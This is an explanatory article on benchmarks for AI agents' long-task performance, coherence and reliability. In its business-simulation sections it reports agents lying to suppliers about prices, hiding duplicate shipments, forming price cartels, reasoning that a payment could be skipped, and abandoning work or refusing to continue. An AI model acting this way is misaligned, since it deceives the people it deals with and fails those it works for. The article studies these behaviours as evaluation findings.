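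File names help people decide what to open. An agent can search the text of every file in seconds, so it needs the names less, but a slightly wrong search term can send it off course. The researchers changed the names and the prompt together, so the experiment doesn't show that scrambled names help models. The names may have made the task a little harder for o1 while the new prompt made it much easier. The researchers also did only about a hundred runs across the two versions. If they split the runs equally, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they saw about one time in ten.

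One of METR's own code issues asked for simple comments in ten Python files. The code's maintainers needed less than five minutes, yet three models failed in all of about 30 runs. A contractor who was new to the code took 93 minutes. Contractors often got stuck because they didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble keeping track of the wider codebase.

Newer tests show similar mismatches. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating a computer, found that 76% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour. Closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen is trivial for a person, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably because the window may have moved by the time it clicks.

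The time a task takes people can overstate its difficulty as well as understate it. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a test of command-line work, includes jobs spent mostly waiting for a program to compile or a model to train. These take people as long as complicated jobs do, but an agent only has to give the right command and wait. Agents' success depended mainly on how many commands they had to get right in sequence.

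A messiness score therefore has to reflect what is awkward for agents, which can change as agents change. The moving pop-up could be much easier for an agent that received a continuous video feed, even though the task would be the same for a person.

### Weak points of the score

METR chose the 16 factors partly because it thought they affected the models of the time, and it expected each one to make tasks harder. Kwa and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. They also expect the score to work less well for models released long before or after their analysis. Newer models may have overcome some of these factors and have trouble with others that aren't on the list.

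But the 8-point figure could also be too low, because longer tasks tended to be messier. METR fitted the effect of length first, so the length curve already included some of the effect of messiness. Very few short tasks had high messiness scores, which makes it hard to tell how much of the trouble with a long task comes from its length.

Three people made all the messiness labels, and the paper does not report how often they agreed. Some of the questions require a lot of guesswork, such as what a worker at the 20th percentile would get wrong. The meeting example shows how easily a score can move by one point, which is the size of the step the regression measures.

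Adding up the answers also gives every factor the same weight, even though an irreversible mistake can end a job and looking something up may take a minute. Some factors also overlap. A job that the agent can't reset is often one in which it can make an irreversible mistake, and such a job gets a point for each. An average effect of 8 percentage points could come from a few factors that matter a great deal and several that hardly matter.

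### A reanalysis with newer models

In June 2026, a researcher used METR's task data to study which properties of a task make it unusually easy or hard for agents. The researcher gave GPT-5.4 access to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. These included whether the agent could easily check its score and undo its mistakes, and whether the task resembled what models train on or needed new ideas.

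The researcher then calculated how far the success of four newer models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) on each task departed from each model's time-horizon curve. The researcher averaged these residuals across the models to measure how hard each task was for its length, much as the 2025 analysis had done.

Almost none of the factors predicted how well agents performed. The three that the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the wider set, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew stood out. After a correction for the number of factors tested, even that was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures. The correction is strict, but few factors would have been significant without it.

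The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that problems with the method and the data hid the pattern. METR's tasks may be too similar to reveal one, since nearly all are software problems that a program can score. GPT-5.4's ratings may be wrong, and yes-or-no ratings are a crude measure of something like how much creativity a task needs. The human completion times are imperfect, and so is the scoring of runs in which an agent cheated. Some tasks rely on websites that have changed since people attempted the tasks. Several factors may also interact in ways that testing them one at a time can't detect.

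The familiarity ratings seem especially doubtful. They are guesses by GPT-5.4, because AI companies publish little about the tasks they train on. The newer models also complete most of the shorter tasks, so there are hardly any failures on those tasks to explain.

This null result is only limited evidence against the 2025 finding, because the two analyses tested different things. METR added 16 factors together, while the reanalysis used a different list and mostly tested factors one by one. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5. If 16 unrelated factors contributed equally to that correlation, each would have a correlation of only about −0.125. In a sample of 100 tasks, chance produces a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in five. Individual factors could therefore be too weak to detect even if their total matters.

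It is hard to say with confidence which factors are responsible. It is also unknown whether METR's 16-point score would still predict failure in 2026 models, since nobody has repeated the original regression on them.

### Cheap checking and familiar work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has offered a rival explanation that puts less weight on messiness in general. He has argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. An agent that can test its work after every change can catch mistakes that might otherwise end up in its final answer, and try again.

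The 2025 paper contains some support for this. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while observing its behaviour sparingly. Kwa and colleagues also describe agents that guessed how to use an unfamiliar piece of software and read the manual, which was on the same computer, only after getting an error message. The error message gave the agents an easy check on their guess, and without it they might not have noticed they were wrong.

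MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests agents on work that is very long but very easy to check. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or going online. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original with any input, read its documentation, and try its own version on a set of visible tests at any time. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent that merely stores the expected outputs will fail. A solution counts only if it passes every test. Such a task would probably score about 2 on METR's list, because the program is real and the agent has to explore how it behaves.

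Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even two weeks is about 80 working hours, compared with the 12-hour horizon METR had estimated for the model's predecessor. But one success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, and the human time is an estimate. The best versions of gotree also failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule. Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs.

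METR has suggested two reasons why agents do so much better on MirrorCode than on its own older tasks. MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification that they can check their work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar tasks. These explanations are hard to separate because tasks that are easy to check are also likely to be familiar. Companies train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is simplest when a program can check the result. METR points out that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material.

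If easy checking by itself improves an agent's results, a company could get better results on an unfamiliar job by writing tests for it first. The tests would help less if agents do well mostly because they are familiar with the kind of task.

Models may also have seen the original programs during training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of it. So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

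*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark that keeps all of its tests hidden, produced very different results. Agents had to rebuild 200 programs, given each finished program and its documentation. No model fully succeeded on any of them. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that rebuilt gotree, did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The agents could compare their version with the original on any input, but they had to decide what to compare.

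The visible tests may not explain the whole difference, because the two benchmarks also use different programs, and ProgramBench includes enormous ones such as the video software FFmpeg. The effort differed greatly as well. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench and stopped after about 93 steps, far below the limit of 1,000. It may have stopped because it had no sign that its version was still wrong, or because the simple harness did little to keep it working. Running the same programs with and without visible tests, using the same harness and budget, would show how much the tests contribute.

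## Staying coherent over thousands of steps

Rebuilding a program is hard at every stage, so tests like ProgramBench can't isolate the effect of a job's length. Researchers have therefore built simulations in which most steps are easy, such as emailing a supplier or filling a shelf, but the agent has to take hundreds or thousands of them toward one goal. These simulations test long-run coherence, which means keeping to a goal and to established facts for the whole run.

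### Why a run of easy steps can fail

In the half-life model, every stretch of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If $p$ is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% is

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

For an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, $H$ is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps could easily miss, lets the agent handle jobs ten times as long.

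In a long run, $p$ may not stay the same. Once the context window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, which might contain a detail the agent still needs, such as a supplier's account number. The agent can save such details in a file, but then it has to look there at the right moment. Its plans can also drift. An agent told to maximise a year's profit may spend weeks disputing one invoice because the dispute takes up most of the text it can see.

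Errors can also lead to more errors, because a language model continues the text in front of it, and mistakes in that text make further mistakes more likely. For example, an agent might err on 0.1% of steps until its first error and on 1% of steps afterwards. Over 100 steps, it would make 0.14 errors on average, compared with 0.10 if its error rate stayed at 0.1%. Over 1,000 steps, it would make 4.3 errors instead of 1, so a short test would barely reveal the problem.

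Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. On each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, so only the execution could go wrong. When they planted more errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. This happened in larger models too, but mostly not in models that reason before they answer. Leading models now work that way, so errors in their own transcripts may affect them less. An error can still survive in an agent's notes, though, and the agent can then treat it as fact in later steps.

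### A vending machine as a test

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them orders, giving a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach its storage a few days later. A second agent stands in for a person or robot on site, and it fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash when the first agent tells it to. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the first agent can also skip to the next morning.

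GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using web data about the real companies. The simulation calculates sales with a formula based on each product's normal price, normal sales volume and sensitivity to price. It then adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds random noise.

The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save any amount of information in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

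Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini $907. One person with no previous knowledge of the task made $844 in a five-hour session. Sonnet's worst run had no sales and ended at $476, which is the starting money minus twelve daily fees. The person had only one run, so we can't compare the variation directly, but they thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried.

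Counting stock in the score was a weakness. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in the bank, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. In that top-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though its storage was already full of them.

### How the runs broke down

Most breakdowns began when the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agents could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours or checking the storage again, but they looked for another explanation and acted on it.

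In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrote to a support team that did not exist and then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and refused to continue. o3-mini began describing its actions in plain text instead of calling the tools, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. It sent daily emails threatening legal action, and the notice it gave shrank to one second.

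A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early. Hundreds of messages later, it found that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to fill the machine, then tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up. On average, Sonnet made its last sale 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, while Haiku made its last sale 24 days before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day of the last sale was 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with more memory than with less. They conclude that growing input alone can't explain the breakdowns.

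They are right that growing input did not cause the failures, because the input stopped growing at 30,000 tokens and several models kept selling for weeks after that. The low correlation adds little, because it comes from only nine averages and is mostly due to one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. The comparison also doesn't rule out forgetting, since an agent starts losing old messages once its memory is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. The transcripts are better evidence against forgetting. An agent that treats an expected delivery date as proof of delivery has drawn the wrong conclusion from an email it can still read.

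### The second version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms of an offer, and even honest ones expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can close down, and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Each run covers a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is now the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts.

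These are average balances over five or six runs per model, as of late September 2026. Any ± figures come from the leaderboard.

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

Total collapses no longer dominate the top models' results as they did in 2025. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. A newer model isn't always better, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made about a third as much money as GPT-6 Astra, even though it scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam.

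Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than either model's ± figure. Even for Astra's lead of about $4,300 over Opus 5, the significance depends on what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation of five runs, the lead is about four standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. If it is already a standard error, the lead is less than two standard errors. More runs would help but are expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that one simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so thirty runs of Astra would cost over $24,000.

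Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's average. The estimate suggests that agents could earn much more, but it was calculated without people playing the game, so it doesn't show how an ordinary person would do over 3,000 messages. The only measured human result is the single five-hour session from the first version, which had different rules.

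### Notes, delays and demand that changes

An agent running a vending machine can see the effect of a bad price in the next day's sales. Three simulations from 2026 delay or hide the consequences of the agent's decisions, and they differ in what the agent can remember.

| | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench | MerchantBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | start-up that takes on contracts | subscription software company | online shop |
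| Length | one year | 500 days | 365 days |
| Starting money | $200,000 | $1 million | 2,000 yuan and a 1,000-yuan deposit |
| Memory | last 20 turns and a notepad | a memory file, with the history cleared every week | a compressed history, plus memory tools in one of two harnesses |
| Runs | 12 models, 3 each | 16 models, 3 each | 8 models in 2 harnesses, 3 each |
| Best model | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million on average | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in its best run | Qwen3.7-Max, 59,460 yuan on average |

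*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is built around note-taking. About a third of the clients are traps that offer good money, but once the agent accepts a job, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from the pattern of failed jobs, and it can see only its last 20 turns. Unless it writes the client's name in its notepad, it will probably accept another job from the same client.

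Only five of the twelve models made a profit on average, and trap clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Two-thirds of the runs never recorded a client to avoid. The three best models, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, noticed that the workload had grown, wrote down which clients were responsible and accepted far fewer of their jobs, but in one run Opus still accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist.

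According to He et al., use of the notepad is the strongest predictor of success. But agents don't always follow their own notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more notes per turn than GLM-5, yet it went bankrupt in two of three runs, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet wrote a correct formula for whether a job could be finished in time, along with a rule to do one job at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them.

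The researchers interpret this as a gap between reasoning and action, and the ignored formula supports that interpretation. The broken one-job rule is less clear evidence, because every agent's instructions include the sentence "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible." Sonnet may have gone back to those instructions rather than lost track of its plan.

More memory did not reliably help. When He and colleagues let four models see 30, 40 or 50 turns, three of them did best at 30 and sharply worse with more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. Each setting was run only three times, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the results suggest that seeing too little of their history is not the only reason agents fail.

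*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests whether an agent can coordinate many decisions whose effects arrive late. The agent uses 34 tools and a database of 19 tables to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and a drop in quality may show up only later, when customers cancel. Customers' expectations also rise as competitors improve.

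Only three of the sixteen models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and the headline figures come from each model's best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A fixed set of rules that used no language model made $15.8 million, more than any agent. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tried many versions of the rules in the simulation and kept the best one. Still, it shows that an unchanging plan could make money in this market, and that no agent found and kept to a plan as good.

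*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a year of demand data for 98,843 products from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The agent lists up to 50 products at a time and can act every 12 simulated hours. Each sale uses up cash immediately, but the payment and any refund or bad review come later. Demand is seasonal, so a selection that works well in June may do poorly in December.

Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,610 yuan, and the best combination of model and harness reached 27.3% of that. Some agents gradually stopped working. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, and took no action on 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Others kept acting but stuck to a bad policy. The people moved towards more expensive products as their cash grew, while several models stayed with cheap ones all year.

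Two of the runs show how a wrong note or belief can shape months of work. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that if it removed weak products, their customers would buy the remaining ones. In this simulation, demand for each product is independent of the others, so removing products only lost sales. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In a Qwen3.7-Max run, the agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation. It stopped filling empty slots on day 282, with 83 days left, and corrected the mistake only after day 285 passed and the simulation continued.

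### What a bank balance hides

An agent may end these simulations with a low balance because it is bad at business rather than because it lost coherence. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents so, every model they tested still lost money. Fifty days may be too short to earn back the cost of finding customers, but the result makes it hard to blame the losses in the full version on length alone.

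A high balance can be just as hard to interpret. In its best CEO-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base but had lost it all by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420. Both finished with more cash than they started with. Running down a company before a known end date can be a sensible way to maximise cash, but it is not evidence that the agent could have kept the business going.

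Luck also affects results, especially when averages come from three or five runs. Qwen3.7-Max, the best agent on MerchantBench, had a standard deviation equal to 55% of its average. Chen and colleagues used one random seed (the number that fixes the simulation's chance events) for all their runs. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the ranking might change in a different market.

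The harness can change the result as much as the model does. On MerchantBench, a harness with built-in planning and memory tools raised final assets by 53% on average but slightly lowered them for Kimi K2.6. On CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their makers' own coding harnesses than in the researchers' very simple one. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this, since the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day.

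Vending-Bench Arena also lets researchers observe agents' conduct, because several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. During a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Japanese news aggregator TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000. Andon Labs later found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games.

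Agents also mislead suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the reduced figures were the old one's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that follows such a policy for months is coherent, and scoring it by its bank balance doesn't penalize the deception.

Honest agents sometimes seem to earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests and has the highest balance, so deceit isn't necessary for a top score. Chen and colleagues add that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that a real company would ignore, which could make bluffing more profitable in the simulation than in real business.

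It is also unclear how far this conduct reflects what agents would do with real customers. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. (Andon Labs also has agents running physical machines, where that excuse is not available.)

### Separating coherence from profit

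MerchantBench includes a measure of whether an agent keeps working. For each 30-day period in the year, Shi and colleagues calculate the share of turns on which the agent used at least one tool, and they report the lowest share. The three people scored 100%, as did the simple rule-based program, which made 24,480 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.4% in the simpler harness but made only 40,890 yuan, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 22.2% in the other harness and made 59,460. The measure detects agents that have stopped working, but it doesn't show whether an agent's activity is useful.

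In CEO-Bench, agents forecast each week how much cash they will have four weeks later. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors in the first month than three of the weaker models. These forecasts depend on business sense as well as memory, so asking agents for facts already recorded in the simulation would be a cleaner test of memory.

Andon Labs' rule for counting lies helps to separate dishonesty from memory errors. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The remaining false statements may be memory errors, and evaluators could count those too.

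Other checks would need only the logs of a run or a small change to the simulation:

| Possible cause of a low balance | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped working | Its share of active turns, month by month |
| It lost track of the facts | Regular questions about the date, its cash and its open orders, marked against the simulation's own record |
| It ignored its own plan | A count of decisions that break a rule in its notes |
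| It had bad luck | Several sets of random events, each used for every model |
| It has poor business judgement | Its results on single decisions, with all the relevant facts in view |

Evaluators could also test the effect of a long transcript. They could pause a run halfway, copy the state of the business and hand it to a fresh agent with the same model and notes but none of the earlier messages. If the fresh agent then earned more than the original, the earlier messages were probably doing harm. If it earned less, the notes had left out something useful. If both did equally badly, the cause would more likely be the notes they shared, the model's judgement or the state of the business by then. CEO-Bench already comes close to the fresh-agent half of this experiment, because its agents start each simulated week with only their instructions and a memory file. Its results therefore depend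 on what agents write down and how well they use it, and can't show how a long transcript affects them.

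## Consistency across repeated attempts

GPT-5.6 Sol ran CEO-Bench three times, making a large profit once and going bankrupt twice, so its average result would not resemble any of the runs. Consistency is how similar an agent's results are when it repeats the same task. Most of the evidence on it comes from shorter tasks, because such long simulations cost too much to repeat many times.

An agent that always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the rest averages 50%, and so does an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, but two measures based on repeated attempts can. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed.

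| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |

Which agent is more useful depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If a program can check every attempt and failures do no harm, B is better, because it solves most tasks within three tries. If every attempt issues a refund to a real customer, A is better, because its owner can learn which half of the tasks not to give it. An 80% time horizon would not distinguish the two agents either, since 80% is also an average over tasks.

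Evaluators have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts each task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\operatorname{mean}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\operatorname{mean}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the mean is over tasks and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. With three successes in five runs, 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the success rate would give 36%, which is too high on average because it lets one lucky run count twice.

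### Customers with a hidden script

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer-service agents. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a company's database. It talks to a customer played by GPT-4, which follows a script the agent can't see.

In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to return the bottle, which saves more. A program then checks that the return is the only change to the database and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent's wording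 is otherwise unrestricted. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss rule violations, such as issuing the return before the customer has confirmed it.

The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each repeat of a task uses the same script and database, but the simulated customer's wording changes. An agent must handle these different wordings to get a high pass^k, and some failures may start with an odd message from the customer. To find faulty scripts, the researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved.

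In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have solved only 2% eight times in a row ($0.61^8$). If it had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, like agent A, the figure would have stayed at 61%. The actual result was in between because GPT-4o could solve some tasks nearly every time but not others. METR found a similar mixture in GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon.

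Leading models now solve more than 80% of tasks in the older τ-bench domains on one attempt, according to *τ-knowledge* from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench. Sierra has added a harder banking domain with 698 documents of policies and product details. Each task requires information from an average of 18.6 documents. At launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2 did best, with a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

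Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent will solve a task three more times in a row after solving it once. That chance rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5. Sierra ran the later models at maximum reasoning effort and gave them a choice of search tools, which may have caused some of the gain.

Measuring repeated success can also change a ranking. On the *Dev Set Leaderboard* for CAR-bench, another agentic benchmark, GPT-5.2 scores 68% on one attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 67%. On pass^3, which requires success on all three attempts, Opus leads by 58% to 53%.

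### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent's pass^k rises when it learns to solve more tasks, even if it becomes no more consistent on the ones it sometimes fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, which they define as the average success rate. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than a low failure rate. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time, robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, predictability is whether it can predict its own failures, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules.

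The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code before giving a short answer. People answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The researchers ran each task five times under ordinary conditions, and also ran it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

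The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains. Each agent's figure combines its results on the two benchmarks, and higher is always better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Trajectory, mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
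| Consistency | Trajectory, order | Whether runs use actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
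| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of the above in one number | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

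For outcome consistency, let $p$ be the share of an agent's runs at one task that succeed. The score, with the mean again taken over tasks, is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\operatorname{mean}\left[(2p-1)^2\right]$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1. Agent B would score 0 with unlimited runs, but five runs can't split evenly. On average, B gets the same result in all five runs on 1 task in 16, which scores 1, a four-to-one split on 5 in 16, which scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split on the remaining 10 in 16, which scores 0.04. Its expected score is 0.2. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has an expected score of $1/K$ after $K$ runs, so evaluators should compare scores only when the number of runs is the same. They can also correct for this inflation by using $(K\,C_{\text{out}}-1)/(K-1)$,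 which brings B's expected score to 0.

An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five attempts. Older reports of outcome consistency between 30% and 75% predate the correction, so they aren't comparable with the figures here.

The two trajectory metrics compare pairs of runs. The researchers compare the mix of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs use each kind of action in the same proportions. They compare order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches, reads and then edits, and another reads, searches and then edits, the mix score is 1, but the order score is 0.33 because two of the three actions need changing. To score resource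 consistency, the researchers divide the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean and average the results. The score is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is that average.

All three robustness metrics have the same form:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}},\,1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% when the instructions are reworded has a prompt robustness of 0.9. The Brier score compares the agent's confidence $c_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

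$$P_{\text{Brier}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

An agent that is 90% sure and right loses 0.01 on that task. If it is 90% sure and wrong, it loses 0.81.

### Combining the scores

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Predictability is the Brier score, and robustness is the average of its three metrics. Consistency is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. The two trajectory metrics are averaged first so that trajectory consistency doesn't count twice.

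Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score. If one agent got the same result every time it attempted a task, and another had a 50% chance of success on every attempt but matched the first on everything else, their overall scores would differ by 0.11. For anyone who cares mainly about repeatable results, outcome consistency on its own is more useful than the overall score.

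Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total because a rare disaster would disappear in an average. They calculate it as

$$R_{\text{safety}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times(\text{average severity of violations})$$

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. This separate score has the same weakness, though. An agent that breaks no rules in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible damage in the other 1% would score 0.99. To see the danger, a reader needs the number of severe violations. On τ-bench those were rare in recent models, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the violations, so errors in its judgement affect these results too.

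### What the researchers found

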